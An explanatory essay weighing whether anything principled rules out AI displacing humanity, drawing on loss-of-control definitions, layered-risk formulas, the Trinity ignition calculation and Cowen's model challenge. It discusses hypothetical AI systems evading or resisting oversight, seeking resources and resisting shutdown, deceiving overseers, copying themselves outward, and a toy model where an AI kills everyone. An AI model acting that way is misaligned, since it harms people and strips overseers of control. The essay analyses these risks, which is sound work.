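# Is there a principled reason to expect that AI will not displace humanity?

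## What the claim says and what could support it

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. One of its oldest concerns is that machines could push humanity aside. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised early versions of the concern, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence for policymakers. Experts still disagree widely. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The concern usually centres on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, though some researchers think weaker systems would be enough.

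Many people are confident that AI will not displace humanity. A principled basis for that confidence would be a theorem, a physical law or a well-tested mechanism that rules out displacement or limits its probability. A hunch or a short record of safety would not be enough. Whether a principled basis exists depends in part on which outcome "displacement" refers to.

### Displacement without malice

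The dusky seaside sparrow was a songbird of the Florida marshes. People flooded its nesting grounds on Merritt Island to reduce the mosquitoes around Kennedy Space Center, and later drained marshes along the St. Johns River to build a highway. Environmental History Now's *When Extinction Came to Disney World* (2023) reports that the flooded enclosures covered 26,973 acres by 1989, and that ecologists at the time estimated that chemical spraying had contributed to a 70% decline of the sparrows on the island. The engineers had nothing against the sparrow, but by 1979 only six were known to exist, all of them male, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, and the last one died on 17 June 1987.

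In casual displacement, people lose resources, control or their lives as a side effect of what AI systems do, even though no one is hostile to them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a related comparison, which he calls "the gorilla problem", according to the NZ Herald. The future of gorillas now depends on humans, a species that overtook them.

These comparisons show that a machine could be dangerous without being malicious. They do not show that people's relation to AI will be like the sparrow's relation to people, because people design and test AI systems and decide where they can work, a kind of control sparrows never had over the engineers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the point about malice without comparisons to animals. It argues that a system working on almost any task may do better with more resources or longer operation, so it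 can cause harm without wishing any. It adds that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that a capable AI need not seek power.

Displacement can take several forms, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Extinction is the hardest to establish. People live all over the planet in very different circumstances, so, as Sienicki and Sienicki argue, anyone who predicts extinction has to explain not only how an unprecedented disaster could happen but also why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail.

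Loss of control is a broader category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In the active version, systems evade or resist oversight. In the passive version, people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or fear falling behind competitors, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also describes the passive version.

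*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, losing control of an AI system differs from losing control of what people care about, such as a dependable supply of food. AI could disrupt the food supply without gaining control of anything. People might also keep the food supply secure even if they had no direct control over some of the AI systems around them.

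A loss of resources can be even harder to notice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a relative loss, in which people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy, from an absolute loss, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. An absolute loss could happen if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable while total output rose.

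### Three strengths of the claim

"AI will not displace humanity" can mean that no system anyone could build would ever do so. A single possible counterexample would refute this claim, so only something equally general, such as a theorem or a law of nature, could support it.

The claim can also mean, more modestly, that AI *will not* displace humanity. In this version, a system that could displace humanity is possible, but either nobody will build one or something will stop it. Anyone who makes this claim needs to explain what that something is and why it will keep working.

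The weakest version is that displacement is *unlikely this century*. A probability estimate is enough to support it, and it would be true even if AI displaced humanity in 2150. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The argument starts from the premises that systems able to do this will be possible by then, and that incentives and coordination failures will lead somebody to build whatever is possible. Other philosophers consider thousands of years, over which small recurring risks add up. The time limit matters because a reader could reject Dung's conclusion and still expect displacement eventually.

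Debates on the subject often switch between these versions. Describing a possible catastrophe rebuts the claim that AI cannot displace humanity, but not the claim that it is unlikely to. Finding flaws in one scenario does not establish that AI will not displace humanity, since other scenarios remain. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, regards "probability of doom" as a misleading concept because human choices could make doom almost inevitable or extremely unlikely. The claim that displacement is unlikely this century is therefore partly a forecast of how people will behave.

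### Kinds of support

The angles of a triangle on a flat surface add up to 180 degrees. This is a theorem, so measurement can't make it more certain. Suppose a traveller goes from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way around it, and back to the pole. The route is a triangle with three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. The theorem is still correct, but it assumes a flat surface, and the Earth's surface is curved. For a triangle the size of a football pitch, the error is too small to matter, though showing this requires a separate argument about the size of the error.

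A theorem about AI applies to the world only as far as its premises hold there. A proof that a program is safe relies on a mathematical description of the program, the hardware and the surroundings, and it doesn't guarantee safety where that description is wrong. Theorems that count against safety have the same limit. For example, a proof that no single procedure can judge the safety of every possible program doesn't establish how well engineers can judge the ones they build.

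Physical laws rest on observation, but they apply to every device that anyone could make. If a heavy ball hung from the ceiling is released at chin height without a push, it will not swing back any higher, because energy is conserved, so the person standing there can keep still. Superintelligence would face limits of this sort too. Nielsen lists arithmetic, the laws of physics and probably some known limits of computation. But a law protects people from a harmful act only if it makes that act impossible, and these limits still allow many such acts. People used dikes to flood the sparrow's marshes, for example, without breaking any law of nature.

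A household fuse is a tested mechanism. Too much current heats a thin strip of metal until it melts, which stops the current. Engineers know why this works and have tested it with currents far above normal. That justifies strong confidence within the tested range but much less outside it, because at a voltage well above the fuse's rating, current can jump the gap left by the melted strip. Similarly, an AI safeguard tested on weaker systems might fail on stronger ones.

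Insurers can use past records to predict next year's kitchen fires fairly well without understanding any particular fire, provided that next year's kitchens resemble last year's. Such records are a poor guide to something new that somebody makes on purpose. Nielsen illustrates this with Ice-9, a fictional form of ice from a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes any water it touches. The oceans have never frozen in this way, which is good evidence that Ice-9 will not form by chance in the next thousand years, but very weak evidence about whether a chemist could design it. Even a fairly simple arrangement of molecules may never have occurred by accident.

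Finally, institutional safeguards could support the claim. Many countries banned lead in petrol once the harm was clear, and the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, largely dealt with the ozone hole. These cases are evidence that societies can notice a danger and change course, but they do not establish that societies will do so when the harm is fast or irreversible, or when breaking the rules is profitable. An institution might count as a tested mechanism if it had a long record of controlling the same kind of threat, but no regulator has such a record with systems more capable than its inspectors.

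The strongest kinds of support are scarce on both sides, and Nielsen thinks this is partly due to the nature of the subject. A route to extinction that a person can spell out does not, by definition, require superhuman intelligence. Publishing a detailed route could be dangerous, and a convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent what it predicted. So although the case for catastrophe is still vague, its vagueness is only weak evidence that there is no danger.

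### Aims and the means to them

Alignment means that an AI system has the aims its makers or users intend. It can fail without anyone noticing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to go to that location rather than to collect the coin, and nobody could have told this from its success during training.

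Control, in the narrower sense that applies to AI systems, is people's ability to correct, limit or stop a system whatever its aims. Either control or alignment can exist without the other. A reliable off switch may keep a misaligned system from doing harm, and people may be unable to stop a system even if it is well aligned.

Much of the argument about superintelligence depends on two further ideas. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If it is true, we cannot infer from a system's intelligence that it will be kind. But the thesis implies nothing about which goals are likely, so it is not by itself a reason for alarm. Some people reject it because they think any sufficiently intelligent being would recognise moral truths and act on them.

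Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means. An agent whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to sell shoes would both do better with more computing power, and both would fail if somebody switched them off. If the claim is right, an AI that is indifferent to people could still harm them, because the resources it pursues are often ones that people are using. Several mathematical results address the dispute over how strong this tendency is and which agents have it.

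### The two-premise argument and its four exits

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, reduces the case for catastrophe to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The conclusion follows from these premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. The paper describes four main ways a premise could be false. The first premise is false if a scientific barrier or a ban on the research keeps AI from becoming extremely powerful. The second is false if powerful AI has goals that give it no reason to destroy humanity, or if people can reliably detect and disable any system that would.

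Each way humanity might avoid displacement faces an obstacle. A scientific barrier has to withstand the talent and money now going into AI. It also has to stop progress early, since millions of human-level systems running the economy and weapons might be dangerous enough to displace us. A ban needs worldwide agreement among rivals who would each gain by continuing to develop AI. AI systems with suitable goals have to keep them despite competition for scarce resources and friction over human attempts to control the systems. Oversight has to work almost perfectly for a very long time, although it depends on people and off switches that can fail.

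Cappelen and colleagues treat the four as layers of protection, any one of which is enough. The probability of destruction is then the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on through the fourth:

P(destruction) = P(no barrier) × P(no ban | no barrier) × P(unsuitable goals | neither) × P(oversight fails | none of the other three)

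If each layer has an even chance of working, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 90% per layer it is one in ten thousand, and at 10% it is about 66%. These inputs are illustrations, not measurements. The paper concludes that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence to rule out a significant risk. That seems hasty, because 69% per layer already brings the total below 1%, and whether 69% is unreasonable depends on the reasons behind it. However, the conditions in the formula make high figures harder to defend, since the last term concerns oversight of powerful systems whose goals already conflict with people's, which is harder than overseeing cooperative ones.

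Because the layers' probabilities of failure multiply, a principled reason to expect just one layer to hold would be enough to make the overall probability tiny. But the reason would have to apply to that particular layer. Evidence that bans can work is not evidence about the goals of AI systems, and a proof about one system's goals does not help if a rival builds a different system. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly require those who predict catastrophe to argue separately for every step from the first failure to the permanent loss.

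The scheme also fits casual displacement imperfectly. Cappelen and colleagues count near-extinction and loss of autonomy as failures to survive, but leave out the case in which AI holds political control and people keep considerable private freedom. They suggest that mere "AI indifference", which is all the sparrow received, could be enough for survival, but then argue that competition for resources makes it unstable. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if each AI system did what its designers intended, because firms and states would no longer need human workers.

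People who expect humanity to keep its place disagree about what will protect it. The *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, an online catalogue of reasons not to worry, includes the views that superintelligence will never arrive, that it could not take over, that it would not want to, and that engineers will solve the problem in time. Arguments from physics depend on a barrier of some kind, while arguments from trade, from how little AI would lose by leaving people alone, and from moral understanding depend on the systems' goals. Researchers who hope to design systems that are provably safe want to make goals or oversight dependable, but their sharpest opponents hold that control is provably impossible. People also disagree about whether developers must first show that their systems are safe or those predicting catastrophe must produce a tested model of it.

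## The case that safety must be shown before it is assumed

The claim that AI will never displace humanity covers every system people build, every company or government that runs one, and every future year. One company's good safety record supports only a small part of that claim. This gap is the main reason to demand a principled basis for the claim, and it matters more because displacement might be irreversible.

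### How small risks add up

If the probability of permanent displacement is p each year, humanity avoids it for n years with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A risk of 1% a year leaves about a 37% chance of lasting a century. A risk of 0.1% a year leaves about a 90% chance of lasting a century, but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. If ten developers each add an independent risk of 0.1% a year, the total is about 1% a year, and the chance of lasting a century is again about 37%.

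*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) works out what it would take for anything, from computer files to a civilisation, to last forever. If the yearly risk is constant, however small, the chance of surviving forever is zero. To keep that chance above zero, the yearly risks must shrink fast enough to add up to a finite sum. If a 1% risk halves every year, the risks add up to 2%, and the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. But if the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit and the chance of surviving forever is zero, although the chance of surviving the first thousand years is still about 93%. The finite-sum condition is therefore a serious test of the claim that AI will *never* displace humanity, but it hardly matters for a claim about this century.

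For anything to have a chance of lasting forever, its risk of destruction has to keep falling. Copies can lower that risk if they fail independently. Eubanks imagines someone who stores data on hard drives that each have an even chance of failing in a given year. The person replaces the drives that fail and adds one more every year, which gives the data about a 29% chance of lasting forever. But if there is also a constant risk of an event that destroys all the drives at once, the chance falls to zero. Humanity has no copies, so it would have to get steadily better at predicting and avoiding dangers.

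Backup systems can still make the yearly risk very low. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of living in space, considers two backup units that each fail about once in ten years. Both will be out of action together about 3.8 times in 10,000 years if repairs take seven days, and about 0.5 times if repairs take one day. The study's example target, a 99% chance of surviving a century, allows roughly one catastrophe in 10,000 years, so only the one-day repairs meet it. Even one-day repairs are not enough if a software fault or a power cut can disable both units together.

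The study also points out that a decade without failure cannot establish safety over a century. For example, if the risk of failure is 5% a year, the chance of avoiding failure is about 60% over ten years but less than 1% over a hundred.

The yearly risk from AI may not be constant. It might be concentrated in the years when superintelligence first appears, and well-aligned systems might then help people keep later risks small enough to satisfy the finite-sum condition. But this is a specific prediction about how those systems would behave and who would run them, so it needs its own evidence.

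### Risking other people's lives

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares OpenAI's then-pending decision about whether to release GPT-5 to a taxi driver's offer to jump the gap in an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse. In the AI case, nobody knows the probability of disaster, far more is at stake, and the company has not asked the people at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences strengthen the duty of restraint. It is less clear that the higher stakes do, because the possible benefits of AI are also much larger than five minutes saved.

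Häggström accepts that zero risk is impossible, since even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. But a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, which is a lot for a single product. Häggström takes this figure seriously but does not base the case on it, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions.

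The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI. Aaronson would accept 2%, because AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Häggström replies that the 2% has to cover all releases together, because after 35 releases at 2% each, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive. Häggström puts the current risk well into double digits and admits that others can contest this, but argues that it is up to developers to show that the risk is small before they release a system.

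Consent is harder to apply, because no large engineering project could go ahead if every person had a veto. Häggström instead asks for democratic consent from a well-informed electorate.

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends the same burden of proof by analogy with criminal courts. Prosecutors have to meet a high standard because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. Wrongly dismissing an existential risk would be far worse than wrongly worrying about one, so Price thinks the people who dismiss such a risk need the stronger case. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Official confidence about such figures can be misplaced. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure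 of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

One objection is that this principle would let anyone block anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price answers that leading AI scientists give probabilities of disaster that are far from tiny. But the argument then depends on expert opinion, which is not a principled basis either. A burden of proof is also a rule about what to do, and it doesn't settle what to believe. When a court acquits someone for lack of evidence, it has not established that the person is innocent. Similarly, a developer who cannot show that a system is safe may have a duty not to release it, even if it would have been harmless. The economist Tyler Cowen puts the burden on those who predict catastrophe, asking them for a tested model of it.

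### Nobody has shown that control is possible

Asking developers to prove safety assumes that a proof exists. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, points out that researchers work on controlling highly capable AI as if the problem were solvable, although Yampolskiy knew of no proof, or even rigorous argument, that it is. Yampolskiy adds that computer scientists normally check that a problem is not unsolvable before they invest in it. The worry is about the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Yampolskiy agrees that people can fully verify and control a simple program, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe.

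The lack of a proof that AI can be controlled is not evidence that control is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes a warning on this from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is very worried about superintelligence. Calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, and one working example would refute it. Someone who says "impossible" may have a proof from stated assumptions, or may only be unable to see a way. Yampolskiy goes on to argue for impossibility in the stricter sense, relying on theorems about the limits of computation. Without a proof either way, the belief that engineers will solve the problem in time is a forecast about research.

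### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Physicists have at least once worked out in detail whether a new technology could destroy the world. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* transcribes an interview with Hans Bethe, who led theoretical work on the first atomic bombs. Bethe recalled that in 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion might set off fusion in the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy made the surrounding nitrogen fuse, the reaction could spread through the atmosphere.

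Bethe calculated that an atomic bomb was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists had no experimental data with which to rule it out (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). They exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test of July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the Los Alamos report on the question in 1946, although Häggström describes it as if it came before the test.

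They argue that a reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to X-rays, so this energy escapes without heating the nearby nitrogen.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not know the fusion rate, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. In their most pessimistic calculation, two nitrogen nuclei fused every time they collided. They assumed that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that any likely reaction could provide, and that all of this energy stayed where it was produced. They also checked other reactions, including those between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapour, and found these would add little.

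They called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the safety factor. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out. The safety factor is very large at lower temperatures and falls as the air gets hotter, but its lowest value, at more than 100 billion degrees, is still about 1.6.

A margin of 1.6 is not large, but a separate argument made the worst case irrelevant. The fast particles from nitrogen fusion travel about 57 metres through air, so they would escape from any hot region with a smaller radius, carrying their energy away. To heat a sphere of air of that radius to the dangerous temperature, a bomb would have to split well over a thousand tonnes of nuclear fuel, even if all the energy went into heating the air. The physicists expected at most 1% of the energy to heat the air. The Trinity bomb fell short by a factor of about 100 million. Electrons in such a large hot region would also lose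 extra energy to the light passing through it.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still mentioned a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way. They also warned that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They ended by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental foundation.

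Some of that work followed in the early 1950s, when engineers built an accelerator at Oak Ridge National Laboratory to measure these reactions. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. This mattered because bombs were becoming much more powerful, which reduced the estimated safety margin. The Trinity explosion was equivalent to about 20,000 tons of TNT, and a Soviet bomb in 1961 to 50 million tons.

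### The odds that nobody calculated

In a popular version of this story, the physicist Arthur Compton approved the Trinity test after calculating that the odds of destroying the world were slightly less than one in three million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* traces the figure to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. In Buck's article, Compton would go ahead only if the calculated risk was below three in a million, a threshold nine times as high as the odds in the popular version.

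Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a letter in which Bethe wrote that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". The 1946 report fits Bethe's account because it contains a physical comparison with a margin of safety, but no estimate of the odds of disaster.

### When experts leave something out

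Eight years after that report, American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. Nielsen (2026) explains in *Which Future?* that the designers believed lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb, would not contribute to the explosion, but it reacted and caused the larger yield. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Nielsen is glad that the physicists' mistake was about lithium rather than nitrogen.

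Luck may not fully explain the difference. The designers of Castle Bravo wanted the most accurate estimate of the yield, and omitting a reaction could make that estimate far too low. The 1946 report was meant to set an upper limit on the danger, so its calculations deliberately overstated how much nitrogen would react. That approach protects against errors in the quantities included in a calculation, but much less against a process nobody has considered, so it was reasonable for the report to leave open the possibility of a "less simple" kind of burning.

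Particle colliders raised this problem again, because physicists build them partly to test theories under new conditions. Critics feared that a collision could create a black hole that would consume the Earth, a clump of "strange matter" that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself, or a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would expand at the speed of light.

The usual argument that particle colliders are safe is that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars, often with more energy than any collider can provide, and these bodies have survived. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how physicists had to complicate this argument. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, any dangerous product would be moving fast and might pass through harmlessly, whereas the head-on collisions in a collider could leave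 slow products. Physicists therefore considered collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Dangerous clumps of strange matter from those collisions would end up inside new stars and destroy them, so the number of exploding stars that astronomers see limits how common the clumps can be. This calculation, which had about 30 steps, gave a risk of less than two in a billion for each year that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States operated.

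The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so observers would find that their planet had survived even if most planets had not. They tried to correct for this by using the date when the Earth formed, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* disputes the correction. If planets are equally likely to be destroyed in any year, and observers are equally likely to evolve in any year, then nobody can infer from the Earth's age how often planets are destroyed.

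Physicists gave several arguments that the Large Hadron Collider was safe, each meant to hold if the earlier ones failed. Any tiny black hole it produced should evaporate at once. If it did not, the cosmic-ray evidence would still apply unless black holes could quickly lose their electric charge, and current physics suggests they cannot. Even if both arguments were wrong, any kind of black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

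Such care is necessary because the acceptable probability is so low. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that, for a world population of six billion, the risk is negligible only if it is far below 1.6 in ten billion, the level at which the average number of deaths would be one.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Suppose that a careful study puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is really the probability of a catastrophe *if the study's argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then:

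P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The second part of the sum is then one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the study's estimate. A flaw rate of one in a thousand may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

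An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody knew that radioactivity heats the planet from inside. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test had a good theory, but their model omitted a reaction. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

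A very low estimate of the probability of disaster is not much comfort by itself. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is far higher than that, so most of the total risk comes from the possibility that the reasoning is wrong.

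According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, Mangano objected that anyone could apply a one-in-a-thousand chance of error to everything. Ord replied that the method is only for experiments that could threaten humanity's existence. *Probing the Improbable* adds that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of ending the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The paper also argues that even if its own method has a 90% chance of being mistaken, a risk estimate of one in a billion should rise to about one in ten million.

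The hardest term to estimate is P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. For the atmosphere it was small, because even if the fusion rate had been wrong, ignition would still have required heating a huge volume of air. For AI, people disagree about this term. Suppose a developer argues that the risk from a new system is one in a million, and the argument has a 5% chance of being flawed. If a flawed argument would mean a 10% chance of displacement, the total risk is about 0.5%. If it would mean a one in 100,000 chance, the total is about 1.5 in a million. The total therefore depends heavily on how likely AI systems would be to displace humanity without a working safeguard, and the formula cannot supply that probability.

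Combining independent safety arguments lowers the risk that all of them fail, because that risk is the product of their individual chances of failure, as with the layers of protection that Cappelen and colleagues describe. But if two arguments depend on the same test results or the same assumption about a system's goals, the second adds much less assurance.

### What the AI counterpart would be

*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports that Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology want AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes Tegmark as saying that it is not enough for companies to feel good about the risk and that they "have to calculate the percentage". Tegmark's own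 figure of 90% comes from a mathematical model, so it depends on that model's assumptions.

The proposal would at least make companies state their assumptions, which outsiders could then challenge. Much of the public argument now consists of opposing expectations. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued that the best route to a good future was to give everyone superintelligence and keep power in balance. Wang's difficulty in imagining control doesn't prove that control will fail, and Zuckerberg's approach still needs an explanation of what would keep the balance stable.

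The bomb physicists calculated a safety factor, not the percentage that the name "Compton constant" recalls. An AI version of that safety factor would be more useful than a percentage alone. It would show that, even under pessimistic assumptions, whatever keeps a system under control is stronger by a known margin than whatever pushes it towards escaping.

Nobody knows how to do for superintelligence what Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did when they calculated whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They could express both energy gains and losses as energy per second, but there is no common unit for an AI system's ability to deceive its overseers and the overseers' ability to catch it. They could also set an upper limit on the fusion rate without measuring it, because nitrogen nuclei cannot fuse more often than they collide. AI researchers have no comparable limit on how capable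 a system might become or how many ways it might find around a safeguard. Unlike nitrogen, a capable AI system might also learn how people test it and change its behaviour.

More realistically, developers could rule out a specific route to disaster, such as a system copying itself to outside computers, by showing that the system would need far more access or skill than it has. The argument about the volume of air ruled out ignition in a similar way, by showing that a necessary step was out of reach. Such a result could form part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. But unlike nitrogen, AI models change, and a more capable model may be able to take a step that its predecessor could not, so developers would have to repeat the work for every major release. The result would also cover only the routes that they had thought of.

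### Bridges, medicines and ordinary evidence

An obvious reply is that people cross bridges that engineers cannot prove will survive every possible storm, and often take drugs whose workings doctors don't fully understand. It would be strange to accept evidence short of proof in these cases but reject it for AI. Someone who claims only that displacement is *unlikely this century* also doesn't have to show that the yearly risks have a finite sum.

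This reply is enough to answer any demand for a mathematical proof. A principled basis can be a well-tested mechanism, like the one behind bridges. Engineers know how strong steel is, calculate the loads and build in a margin. Drug companies test a medicine on a small number of people before millions take it. If 3,000 volunteers take a drug and none has a certain reaction, its rate is probably below about one in a thousand. The volunteers take a risk for everyone else, and if something goes wrong, doctors can stop the trial and learn from it.

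The comparison with medicine is fair for today's AI systems in familiar uses. It is weaker for a system that could permanently displace humanity, because a trial would put everyone at risk, not only the participants. People can test systems that are too weak to cause such a disaster, but then they have to explain why the results will carry over to stronger ones. For the first superintelligence, the comparison holds only if people can survive the first failure and correct it.

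The defence of "unlikely this century" also depends on what "unlikely" means. Keeping the total risk from 2027 to 2100 below 10% requires an average yearly risk below about 0.14%. Ordinary evidence could support the judgement that the risk is that low without being conclusive, as with any other forecast. It might include the behaviour of current systems, the pace of safety research, the incentives of companies and governments, and people's record of responding to other dangers. But keeping the total risk below one in a million requires an average yearly risk below about one in 74 million, and this kind of evidence cannot distinguish a yearly risk that low from one in a thousand.

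So a person can reasonably believe that AI probably won't displace humanity this century without a principled basis for that belief. But the belief does not justify taking the risk. The taxi passengers would be right to refuse the jump even with a 99% chance of reaching the other side.

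## The case that the predicted catastrophe is what lacks a model

In Häggström's taxi analogy, the passengers can see that the drawbridge is open. People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe reply that nobody has shown them a comparable danger. Humanity has survived all its inventions so far, including fire, the printing press and nuclear weapons. On this view, the extraordinary claim is that a future invention will wipe humanity out, and anyone who claims this should explain how it would happen in enough detail for others to test the explanation.

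Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* adds that any path from a rogue AI to extinction has checkpoints that would show when a hypothetical danger was becoming a pressing one. People could then wait for those signs before making the danger a priority. This works only if they recognise a checkpoint when they reach it and can still stop there.

### Cowen's challenge

*Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a forum post, quotes Cowen's remarks on the podcast EconTalk in 2023. Cowen had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end, and concluded that about twenty years of serious discussion had not produced one. With COVID and climate change, people can look at a model, decide whether they accept its assumptions and compare it with data. According to *Where's the foom?*, another forum post, Cowen also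 asked for a refereed paper in a leading science journal, with a formal model or calibration showing that the risk is fairly high.

Cowen mainly doubts the second premise of the two-premise argument, that very powerful AI would destroy humanity. He does not expect AI to stay weak, and Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now* lists him among hundreds of signatories of a statement that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years. He presses the doubt partly for policy reasons. The episode description that Cowen (2023) posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* includes the complaint that worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

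People replied to Cowen with three papers, none of which is the kind of model he had in mind. Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI multiplies six probabilities that Carlsmith chose by judgement. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* explain how AI systems could acquire bad aims and which research problems remain open. Someone also built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. Its builder reports that Cowen agreed it was "cool, but not actual evidence".

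A later reply, *A basic economics-style model of AI existential risk*, starts from a standard textbook economy. Each consumer begins with some of every good, always prefers to have more, and trades at prices that balance supply and demand. The model then makes one consumer a superintelligent AI that can kill all the others before trading starts and take what they own. If k is 1 when it does this and 0 when it does not, the AI's budget is:

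budget = (1 − k) × (value of the AI's own goods) + k × (value of everyone's goods)

The theorem is that the model always has an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone, and that no other equilibrium is better for the AI. The proof is short, because an AI that owns everything can't do better by owning less. The post admits that adding the option to kill feels "almost like cheating", and that the model does not address whether a real AI would have that option. The model economy also has no production, so the AI loses nothing when the other consumers die. A commenter pointed out that living people might make things the AI wants.

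The model does show which assumptions lead to the result. A sceptic who rejects the conclusion has to say whether AI will be unable to kill everyone, will have aims that other people's goods would not further, or will gain more if people stay alive. The post ends with the same request that Cowen made, but directed at those who think the risk is minimal, for *their* models.

### Why a good model may be out of reach

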